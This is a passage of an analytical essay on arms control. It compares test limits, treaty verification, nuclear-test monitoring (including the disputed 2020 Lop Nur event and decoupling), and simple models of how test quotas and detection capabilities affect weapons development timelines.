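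Limits on use are more practical, because an attack leaves wreckage, victims and witnesses. Investigators can sometimes recover a drone's computer, and soldiers may report what their own side did. Investigators would still struggle to prove whether a human or a machine chose a particular target. Such limits depend heavily on armies' willingness to obey them, and they take effect after the weapon exists. They would slow development only indirectly, if governments became less willing to fund weapons their forces could not lawfully use.

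The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested two rules of this kind in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a bus carrying troops, which is a lawful target only while it carries them, because a machine might strike it after it had gone back to carrying civilians. The July 2026 draft that the ICRC was commenting on contained neither rule, but it required human judgement and control and called for more testing, in realistic and varied conditions.

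States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the talks' expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This description is reasonable, but it depends on what a weapon can do, so a software update could bring a drone within the definition overnight.

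The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought large changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the same United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

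Many states supported going further. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But at the convention's review conference in Geneva the following month, any of the 128 parties could block a decision. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

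On 21 November the conference settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, so a treaty remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief insists in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). If front-line technology keeps changing every six months, drones will go through about four more generations before the experts finish.

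Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus process. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, recommend the method that produced the ban on cluster munitions, in which willing states committed to a goal, set a two-year deadline and allowed votes. By their count, 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine. Wan and colleagues think the ban still damages the reputation of those who use them. They may be right, but a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably begin without the states that are furthest ahead in making them.

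### A development ban without inspectors

The terms of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention are much broader than those of any test ban. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may still do research, and may keep biological agents in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective purpose, such as making vaccines.

This leaves a boundary even harder to observe than the one the ABM Treaty drew at outdoor prototype tests. In biology, defensive research and early weapons work can use the same laboratories, equipment and staff, and often differ only in purpose.

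The convention also has no inspectors. Britain, which proposed a treaty in 1968, thought verification was not technically possible. The United States had less reason to insist on verification because it had already given up its own biological weapons, which the Nixon administration considered militarily useless. Members can consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

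The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons. By most estimates the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention's ban on development covered all of this work once it took effect in 1975.

Some of the testing took place in the open air on Vozrozhdeniya, an island in the Aral Sea. Satellite photographs could show the buildings and outdoor test areas, but not what the scientists had released or why. The trials produced no signal as distinctive as a missile launch, and Western governments could suspect a violation but not prove one.

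In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but even this did not settle whether the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. By then other governments had learned much more from a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 than from watching the test range.

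Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Many other arms control agreements also lack oversight. Wan and colleagues examined 128 of them from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. The ban still has some value, because most members seem to have no biological weapons programme and the treaty gives them a reason to keep it that way. But it did not stop a large, determined state from developing biological weapons.

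### Inspecting chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans development, but it added inspectors who can check production. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff watch the weapons being destroyed and visit commercial chemical plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none has. Members had declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

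Inspection works better for chemical weapons than for biological ones, partly because a chemical arsenal large enough for a war needs factories and stores, while a biological stock can begin much smaller and leave inspectors less to find. The chemical industry also agreed to inspections, after years of trials to show that inspectors could do their work without taking trade secrets.

The inspectors are much less likely to catch development in a small laboratory. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Whoever was responsible, inspections of declared stocks and factories had not prevented the agent's use. The convention's ban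 on development still matters legally, but the convention's practical strength comes from its controls on production.

Offensive cyber tools can be developed without a visible test. Their developers can build a copy of the target's network in a private building and attack it as often as they like. Before the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, American and Israeli engineers reportedly tried it on similar machines in Israel, where satellites could not have seen the trials. Copying the finished tool requires no factory, and governments hide the copies they place in rivals' networks. That leaves limits on use, such as a promise not to attack hospitals, but if such a promise is broken, investigators may take months to establish who broke it.

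### How much each weapon depends on a visible test

A test limit suits a weapon only if its developers need a full-system test and other states can recognise that test. It does not suit small drones, because their makers test constantly and other states cannot tell which tests matter. It also does not suit a nuclear warhead close to a proven design, because its developers do not need a full-system test.

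The weapons below are in rough order, from those a test limit suits best to those it suits least. Some placements are debatable, particularly in the middle.

| Weapon | Do developers need a full-system test? | Can other states recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| New long-range ballistic missile | Yes, usually many | Yes, by the launch and flight path, though a space launch can look similar |
| Hypersonic missile | Yes | Usually for gliders; less reliably for cruise missiles |
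| Nuclear warhead of an unfamiliar design | Probably, and a newcomer most of all | Yes, unless the explosion is very small |
| Anti-satellite missile | Useful, but near misses and missile defence tests can replace much of it | Yes, if it destroys a satellite |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | Yes | They may see the flight without knowing what the missile is for |
| Large uncrewed aircraft or submarine | Yes for the vehicle, much less for its software | Often for the vehicle, not for the software |
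| Nuclear warhead close to a tested design | No, if the state has enough test data | An explosion would be recognisable, but none is needed |
| Chemical weapon | Some trials | Rarely; factories are easier to check |
| Biological weapon | Some trials | Rarely, even outdoors |
| Small drone and its software | Yes, but the tests are cheap and quick | No |
| Cyber tool | Yes, on a private network | No |

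A weapon can also move down this list during its life. A new ballistic missile needs conspicuous test flights, but once it is in service, its engineers may improve only the guidance software. They can test much of that work in simulation and the rest on the routine flights that missile forces already make. A ban on testing new types would not cover those flights, and a yearly cap would limit their number without revealing which ones carried the new software.

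## What monitoring would need

States can enforce a test limit only if their instruments can detect a forbidden test and tell it apart from harmless activity. An international organisation runs sensors for nuclear explosions and shares the data with its member states. But a few governments own the best sensors for missile launches and most other tests, and they decide what to publish.

| Event | Main sensors | Detection limit | Known way to hide or disguise it | Who holds the data |
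|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Seismometers, plus detectors for sound and radioactive material | About 500 tonnes worldwide; possibly a few tonnes at known test sites | Explode the device in a large cavity | The test ban treaty's organisation and its members; some governments also have better sensors of their own |
| Missile launch | Infrared satellites and radars | Secret; small boosters are harder to detect than long-range rockets | Call it a space launch | A few governments |
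| Interceptor test | Infrared satellites and radars | Secret; a radar can measure the target's speed but not everything the interceptor could do | Use a slow target or a deliberately weakened interceptor | The testing state, and others with radars in range |
| Satellite destruction | Radars and telescopes | Debris larger than about 10 cm in low orbits | Aim to miss, or practise on missiles instead | Several governments and companies; the US military publishes much of its data |
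| Deployment | Imaging satellites | Silos, bases and large vehicles, but not the warheads or software inside them | Tunnels, shelters and mobile launchers | Governments and companies that sell images |

### Launches, intercepts and deployments

Early-warning satellites detect the infrared light from a rocket's exhaust during the few minutes its engines burn. Radars can then measure the missile's speed and path. Governments don't publish the faintest launch their satellites can detect, so there is no public detection limit like the one for nuclear explosions. Thick cloud can hide the exhaust until the rocket climbs above it. A small booster gives off less heat for less time, which makes a cruise missile harder to detect than an intercontinental missile.

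The purpose of a launch is harder to establish than the fact that it happened. China described its 2021 glider flight as a spacecraft test, and according to the United States, Russia flew the 9M729 from a stand that the INF Treaty reserved for naval missiles. A telemetry exchange like START I's would help, but none is in force. No international body collects launch data, so a dispute over a flight may rest on two governments' conflicting claims.

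An interceptor test normally involves two flights, the interceptor's and its target's. Radars can measure the target's speed, which is why American and Russian negotiators chose to cap that speed in 1997. But a state can hide how good its interceptor is by testing it only against easy targets.

A destroyed satellite is much easier to confirm, because its debris stays in orbit for weeks or years and anyone with a suitable radar can count the pieces. A state that wants to avoid leaving this evidence has to fire past the satellite instead of hitting it.

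Deployment involves buildings, roads and vehicles that satellites can photograph. American satellites found the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk before it was finished. Smaller and more mobile weapons are easier to hide, and a photograph of a missile in its launcher doesn't show that it has new guidance software. By the time satellites can photograph a deployed weapon, its owner has usually finished testing it.

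### How the nuclear monitoring network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's organisation in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System. By February 2026, according to CTBTO (2026), 307 of its planned 337 facilities were operating. They use four technologies:

- Seismic stations record waves travelling through the ground, and are the main way to detect underground tests.
- Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, where it can travel thousands of kilometres.
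- Infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also look for radioactive gases that have leaked from underground.

Radioactive material is the best proof that an explosion was nuclear, since an ordinary blast can produce the same ground waves. But a test deep underground may leak very little of this material.

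To tell an explosion from an earthquake, seismologists first compare the types of waves it produced. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. The comparison is much less reliable with a weak signal at one station.

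The network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes, better than the 1,000 tonnes it was designed for, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026). It may detect smaller ones at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two Livermore experts' estimate that such comparisons might reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less.

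The treaty allows inspections of suspicious events, but only after it enters into force. A member could then request one, and if 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agreed, inspectors would look for evidence around the estimated location. The treaty would also let states ask each other for explanations and encourage them to announce chemical explosions above 300 tonnes in advance. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, suggests that advance notice might have prevented suspicion in a case like the one in 2020. The rule would only have helped if the blast was large, because a 10-tonne chemical explosion is far below the 300-tonne threshold.

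### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to conceal it. Decoupling means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands before it reaches the cavity walls, so it pushes on them with less force than it would on rock close to the device, and weaker ground waves reach distant sensors.

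Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described the seismic evidence. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 signal. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). China's foreign ministry had already called the accusation "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

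Floyd, the treaty organisation's head, said on 6 February that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. On 17 February he said it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible because the first ruled out only an event that looked like a nuclear test. Both events were far below 500 tonnes, and Floyd said the data were not enough to establish their cause.

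The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event right near the test site, and Rombach places it beneath the site, but Osugi puts the organisation's coordinates well over 100 kilometres away. The coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, cautioned that nobody could locate the signal precisely.

NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which are consistent with an explosion. But it added that a natural earthquake can produce a similar pattern, especially when only one good station records it. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive material.

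Satellite images didn't settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They noted that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in those tunnels without leaving visible traces.

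Rombach thinks the two signals strengthen the American case, since an explosion could have caused the first and the collapse of the cavity could have caused the second. This is plausible, but a collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, so the calculated locations would have to be wrong by tens of kilometres, which is possible with such a weak signal. The public evidence fits either a small, muffled nuclear test or a small earthquake. China could help by publishing records from its own seismic stations, which would probably be more convincing than another denial.

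### From magnitude to yield

For an explosion in close contact with hard rock, seismologists often use this formula:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

Here mb is the magnitude calculated from compressional waves, and Y is the yield in kilotons. For a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀(Y) is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. The yield is then about 0.0054 kilotons, or roughly 5 tonnes. This is within the 3-to-15-tonne range that Osugi attributes to NORSAR.

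Yeaw gave a figure of 10 tonnes, assuming no cavity, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. The difference is small by seismic standards. The formula also gives 10 tonnes if the true magnitude was 2.95 instead of 2.75, and 3 tonnes if it was 2.55.

If a nuclear test took place in an underground cavity, its true yield would be much larger than its seismic signal suggests. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that the largest reduction in signal on record was 70-fold, in a salt dome. The report gives an expected reduction of 20- to 40-fold in other rock.

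| Assumed reduction in the signal | True yield if it looked like 5.4 tonnes | True yield if it looked like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 20-fold | 110 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| 40-fold | 220 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| 70-fold | 380 tonnes | 700 tonnes |

The 70-fold figures are probably too high for Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling, but Liang says China's past tests there took place in granite or other rock.

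Even the figures without a cavity are rough. Seismologists based the formula on much larger explosions, and it varies with the local rock. The formula also can't show whether there was an explosion. Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes points to a nuclear device, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But he gets that yield by assuming there was a cavity, so it is not independent evidence of a nuclear test.

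The yield matters because it limits what Chinese designers could have learned. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tonnes are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield devices. Tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help designers improve the implosion that sets off a warhead, or prove that a compact weapon works. If China did test that day, a 400-tonne explosion could have been a real step towards a new warhead, while a 5-tonne one could have been a safety check.

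Cheating by decoupling is difficult. In theory, a 20-fold reduction in the seismic signal would make a 10-kiloton test look like one of 500 tonnes. But larger explosions need larger cavities, which engineers have to dig without attracting attention. They also can't be sure how well the cavity will muffle the explosion, and a mistake could reveal the test.

### The Nevada experiment and the talks on site visits

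On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to practise detecting a decoupled test. An NNSA official said the cavity was very large and about 1,000 feet down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* ("US nuclear test move! They set off an explosion 300 metres underground"). Atwood and Winkie reported that the charge was 16 tons and that the experiment was the second in a series meant to imitate the alleged Chinese test.

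The explosives contained tracer chemicals so that researchers could study how gases escape. The researchers also recorded ground movement, infrasound and electromagnetic signals. NNSA (2026) says it will use the data to check scientific models and improve the algorithms that detect nuclear explosions.

This work is useful because analysts have few real decoupled explosions to learn from. But the experiment was probably much smaller than the alleged test. Yeaw equated 10 tons of nuclear yield with 5 tons of conventional explosive, and by that ratio the Nevada blast was equivalent to a nuclear explosion of about 32 tons. The experiment's results also can't show what happened in 2020. If the United States keeps the data secret, other governments will have to take any improved American analysis on trust.

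Visits to test sites might reassure both countries more. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that American officials had been quietly talking to China about its arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October one of Atwood and Winkie's sources said Chinese officials had first raised the idea of reciprocal visits. The two sides had discussed visits to weapons laboratories, and the source said the United States would also be willing to discuss test sites. A former American official suspected that China had raised the idea to create a good atmosphere before a summit.

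China then denied the reports, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*. In an interview before the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would propose inspections in all three countries as part of an agreement to reduce their arsenals, but called such an agreement "a very difficult thing". The summit ended with a promise of talks but no agreement on inspections.

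One reason for pessimism is that China and Russia declined when the Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to Nevada. Visits now would also do little to settle what happened in 2020, because the radioactive gases that inspectors look for mostly decay within weeks or months. They would mainly help by making new secret tests riskier. American officials were also working on a proposal to verify that no low-yield tests take place at nuclear sites, though it was unclear what equipment this would involve.

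### Inspections and military secrets

China may have good reason to refuse visits even if it isn't testing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that sometimes no level of inspection can both catch cheating and keep the inspected state safe. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it probably has more to fear from anything that helps an attacker find or assess its weapons.

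Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him, not because he was hiding weapons. The obstruction made it look as if he was hiding them, and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which each navy could count using spies.

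Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, partly because such monitoring exposes fewer military secrets. Test limits suit this kind of monitoring, since a radar tracking a missile flight reveals little about where the other side keeps its missiles. Very small nuclear tests are an exception. Distant sensors can't identify them, so inspectors have to visit places where a state also does legal, secret work.

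Coe and Vaynman find that states accepted inspections in the rare cases where the risk to their secrets was fairly mild. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can also make inspections acceptable, because a state that used to expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

Their mathematical model also helps show why faster weapons development makes agreements harder. One state promises not to arm, and the other tries to catch it cheating without inspectors. If both states value the future as much as the present, an agreement can hold when:

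[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

In this formula, λ is the chance that secret work produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance of catching the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the agreement, which the cheater can lose. G is what the cheater gains from the weapon, and k is the cost of the work.

In an invented example, λ is 5 per cent, τ is 20 per cent, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. The left side is 2.4 and the right side is 1.5, so the agreement holds. If faster development doubles λ to 10 per cent and nothing else changes, the left side rises to 2.8 but the right side rises to 3.5, and cheating becomes worthwhile. To save the agreement, the other state would have to raise its chance of detection from 20 to about 28 per cent. If it can't do that with satellites, it has to ask for inspectors, which brings back the problem of secrecy.

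### What faster development changes

Faster development leaves less time between the detection of a test and the weapon's deployment. MIRVs entered service about 22 months after their first flight. By comparison, more than five and a half years passed between the seismic event of June 2020 and the American accusation about that date, and the Soviet Union took about six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. Some of this delay was political. But if a weapon needs only months of testing, a dispute that takes years will end long after the weapon enters service.

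The test ban treaty's inspection rules are much better suited to fast development because they would require inspectors to arrive within six days of a request. A missile treaty could also set short deadlines for explaining a suspicious flight and sharing data about it. Deadlines would make it clear much sooner that a state was refusing to cooperate, though they would not force it to tell the truth.

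Cheaper and more frequent tests would also give analysts more to sort. They could still count missile launches fairly easily, but would find it harder to work out which of 50 flights carried something new. Monitoring smaller nuclear explosions creates a similar problem. By the formula for yield, an explosion one unit lower in magnitude is about 20 times smaller. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each one-unit drop, so analysts looking for those smaller explosions would have about ten times as many natural events to rule out.

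AI can help sort monitoring data. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), the treaty organisation already uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions, and intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to find suspicious purchases in trade records. Software can also search satellite images, though this is difficult when states disguise their nuclear sites.

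The same tools can help a state hide its work. Better simulations let engineers replace some visible tests, and 3D printing may let them make parts without a large factory or suspicious imports. A state planning a decoupled explosion could use simulations to predict how much the underground cavity would muffle the seismic signal, although it would have very few real explosions to check the simulations against.

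### A model of hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog built a model to compare how fast these two uses of technology might improve. The model covers countries trying to acquire nuclear weapons in secret, not test limits, but it is useful for thinking about sensors that have to keep up with AI.

The world's ability to detect a secret programme is given a starting score of 50, and a country's ability to hide one a starting score of 20. The hiding score grows smoothly as AI and other commercial technology improve, up to a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve their monitoring after a crisis. When detection is 30 points ahead, as it is at the start, a secret programme is almost certain to be caught. The chance is 55 per cent when the scores are equal and about 12 per cent when hiding is 10 points ahead, and it never falls below 10 per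 cent.

Allison and Herzog assumed an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, based on about ten technically capable countries, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year. They then compared three rates of growth in hiding technology and two plans for improving detection. The ordinary plan adds 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The ambitious plan adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection more reliable whenever it is ahead of hiding. In some versions, the number of attempts also rises up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead.

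The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years:

| Detection plan | Hiding technology doubles every 36 months | Every 25 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Ambitious | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary, with extra attempts | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Ambitious, with extra attempts | About 0 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33 per cent chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means a 76 per cent chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works very well if AI improves slowly, but does little if AI improves very fast. In the fast case, they favour controls on the technology itself, or efforts to make countries less interested in nuclear weapons.

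Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem rather than a forecast, and its scores are not measurements. Their pessimistic result for fast AI depends heavily on the ceilings they chose. Detection reaches only 82 even under the ambitious plan, while hiding can reach 120, so hiding eventually overtakes detection. At the fastest rate, the ambitious plan keeps detection ahead for about 1.4 years instead of 1.1, a gain of only about four months. A model with a lower ceiling for hiding could produce a very different result.

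Their finding about timing is more useful for test limits. When concealment technology is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size. Governments would therefore do better to install sensors and agree on inspection procedures before a new weapon is first tested.

The model also represents hiding as a single skill, which fits a secret laboratory better than a large explosion. AI may help designers need fewer nuclear tests, but it won't weaken the seismic signal from a 10-kiloton explosion in solid rock.

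## What the cases share and how much delay a test limit can buy

Faster weapons design leaves other states less time to respond to a test, so the value of a test limit depends on how many months it adds. Past cases suggest when states will accept such a delay, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of its length.

### Ten limits compared

The table covers six treaties, two pauses without a treaty, and two proposals that states never adopted.

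| Limit | Did engineers need the tests? | Could others see them? | Did it come before testing was complete? | Who lost by it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963: nuclear explosions outside the ground | Yes, but underground tests would do | Yes | Yes, but testing could continue underground | Almost nobody | American testing sped up |
| 1974: nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons | Yes, for new megaton warheads | Yes, with disputes over size | Mostly not | Designers of very large warheads | Work continued on smaller warheads |
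| 1996: all nuclear explosions | Yes, for unfamiliar designs | Yes, except very small ones | Not for the older powers | Newcomers | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested |
| 1972: mobile, sea, air and space-based missile defences | Yes | Usually, but not how capable the equipment was | Yes | Mainly the United States, later on | Engineers dropped one project and redesigned other tests; the treaty ended in 2002 |
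| 1968–70: MIRV flights (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes in 1968, hardly by mid-1970 | The Soviet Union, if it stopped second | No agreement; both sides deployed MIRVs |
| 1979: more than one new type of intercontinental missile | Yes | Flights yes, small design changes barely | Yes | Both sides | The Soviet Union deployed two missiles and called one of them old |
| 1987: ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes | Flights yes, their purpose less so | Only for later missiles | Both sides, though naval missiles stayed legal | More than 2,600 missiles destroyed; the treaty collapsed in 2019 |
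| 2018: North Korea's long-range missile flights | Yes | Yes | Yes, after three flights | North Korea | More than four years without a flight, then three new types |
| 2015: hypersonic missile flights (proposed) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | The United States, Russia and China | Nobody paused; Russia and China deployed |
| 2022: destroying satellites in missile tests | Useful, not essential | Yes | Not for the United States | Almost nobody | No publicly known destructive test up to mid-2025; Russia and China stayed out |

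The limits that restrained engineers most were the ABM Treaty's ban on testing new kinds of defence, the INF Treaty, North Korea's pause, and the 1996 test ban as it applies to unfamiliar warheads. In these cases engineers needed the tests, other states could usually see them, and the limit took effect while engineers still had a lot to learn. Limits that lacked one of these conditions generally restrained engineers much less. The 1974 cap, for example, came after both countries had essentially finished their largest warheads.

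But the same conditions held for MIRVs in 1968 and hypersonic missiles in 2015, and no one stopped in either case. A limit slows a weapon most when its developers badly need more tests, which is also when they least want to give them up. The governments that accepted a limit that set back their own weapons mostly expected something in return. Washington and Moscow both hoped that limiting missile defences would let them avoid a larger missile build-up, and North Korea announced its testing pause shortly before two summits.

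This fits the wider literature. Sean Watts and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work CNAS compares, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the biggest influence on whether states can restrict it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a limit's legal status matters little and states hold back mainly because they fear a rival will respond in kind. SALT II and the 1996 test ban never entered into force, yet their signatories largely complied. Lamberth and Scharre also find that agreements work better when they need fewer countries. The ABM and INF treaties needed only two governments at first, while a hypersonic pause would have needed at least three.

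Ten cases are a weak basis for these conclusions. The United States or the Soviet Union took part in nine of them, often with the same officials and quarrels, so the cases are far from independent. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, which leaves about one case for each combination. Judging that a limit "restrained" engineers also requires guessing what they would have built without it.

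Politics could explain the pattern just as well. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Relations between the major powers worsened between those decades, even though sensors were at least as good.

### An illustrative model of delay

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, except for the sevenfold gain in speed, which NNSA claims for Aires Tide.

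Suppose that engineers need 48 months to design and manufacture a new missile. They then fly it 12 times, at three-month intervals, before the armed forces deploy it. The total time is:

T = D ÷ a + n × g

Here D is the time design and manufacture take with the old methods, a is how many times faster the new methods are, n is the number of flights, and g is the number of months each flight adds.

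| Programme | Design and manufacture | Flight tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods, 12 flights | 48 months | 36 months | 84 months |
| Design seven times faster, 12 flights | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| The same, with four flights | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 12 flights, at most one a year | 7 | 144 | 151 |
| Four flights, at most one a year | 7 | 48 | 55 |
| No flights, simulation only | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Making design seven times faster only halves the total, because flight testing still takes 36 months and would do so even if design were instant. Its share of the schedule grows from 43 per cent to 84 per cent. The exact gain in design speed therefore has little effect on the total. With the nearly fivefold gain implied by the dates from Sandia National Laboratories, the total is 46 months instead of 43.

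A quota of one flight a year adds nine years to the 12-flight programme and three years to the four-flight programme. The delay depends on how many flights the engineers need, not how fast they can design, so better simulation weakens a quota much more than faster design does. A quota also makes simulation more valuable, since each flight that engineers can skip saves them a year instead of three months.

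Cheaper test vehicles, by contrast, would increase the delay the quota adds. If engineers could fly every month, the 12-flight programme would take 19 months without the quota but still take 151 months with it.

The model's testing time is fairly realistic. Dombey (1986), in *The MX Missile Test Program and Alternatives*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, compared test plans for six American missiles and found that each included 20 to 56 development flights. The Air Force planned 20 for the MX, including six in the ten months before deployment, or about one every seven weeks. At that pace, 20 flights would take about 33 months, close to the model's 36.

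The 48 months for design and manufacture may be too short. In July 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that major American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. If 36 months of a 12-year programme went on flights and the rest became seven times faster, the total would still fall to 51 months. But much of the time outside flights goes on budgets, contracts and late suppliers, which a design tool can't speed up much.

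### How many flights are enough

Cutting the flights from 12 to four is the most doubtful step in the model. An extendable nozzle on the MX's third stage failed on the first, third and seventh flights. Engineers who stopped after four flights would have seen only the first two failures and might have believed they had fixed the fault.

Statistics also count against a short programme. If every flight succeeds, the lowest reliability that is still believable at 90 per cent confidence is the R for which Rⁿ = 0.1:

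| Successful flights, with no failures | Reliability is at least |
|---|---|
| 4 | 56 per cent |
| 12 | 83 per cent |
| 22 | 90 per cent |

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 90 per cent confidence that a missile's true reliability was within 10 percentage points of its test results. Dombey showed that meeting this standard took at least 22 flights, even if every flight succeeded. To allow for a few failures, the Air Force needed about 36 operational flights, in addition to the development flights.

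The Air Force planned only 24 flights. It justified this with Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what analysts already believe. In principle, simulation should replace flights in this way, since a well-checked model is good evidence about a missile before launch. But Dombey found that the Air Force had assumed very high reliability was likely, without using data from the MX or earlier missiles, and had used that assumption in place of 12 flights. A government in a hurry could trust an AI simulation too much in a similar way.

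Armed forces also accept more doubt than their own standards suggest. The Air Force planned to deploy the MX almost two years before the operational flights began. Commanders may insist on tests for a new missile, but the Air Force had kept the older Titan in service for more than 15 years without a flight test.

### When the stages overlap

In the model, each stage ends before the next begins. In real programmes they often overlap, which GAO calls concurrency. In 2012 GAO warned that committing to production before development is complete often leads to weapons that perform poorly, cost more and arrive late. GAO reported in 2020 that, despite these risks, the US Missile Defense Agency had fielded defences before it finished their flight tests. In 2024 GAO found that the agency planned to overlap design and production of its next interceptor so that flight testing could start sooner.

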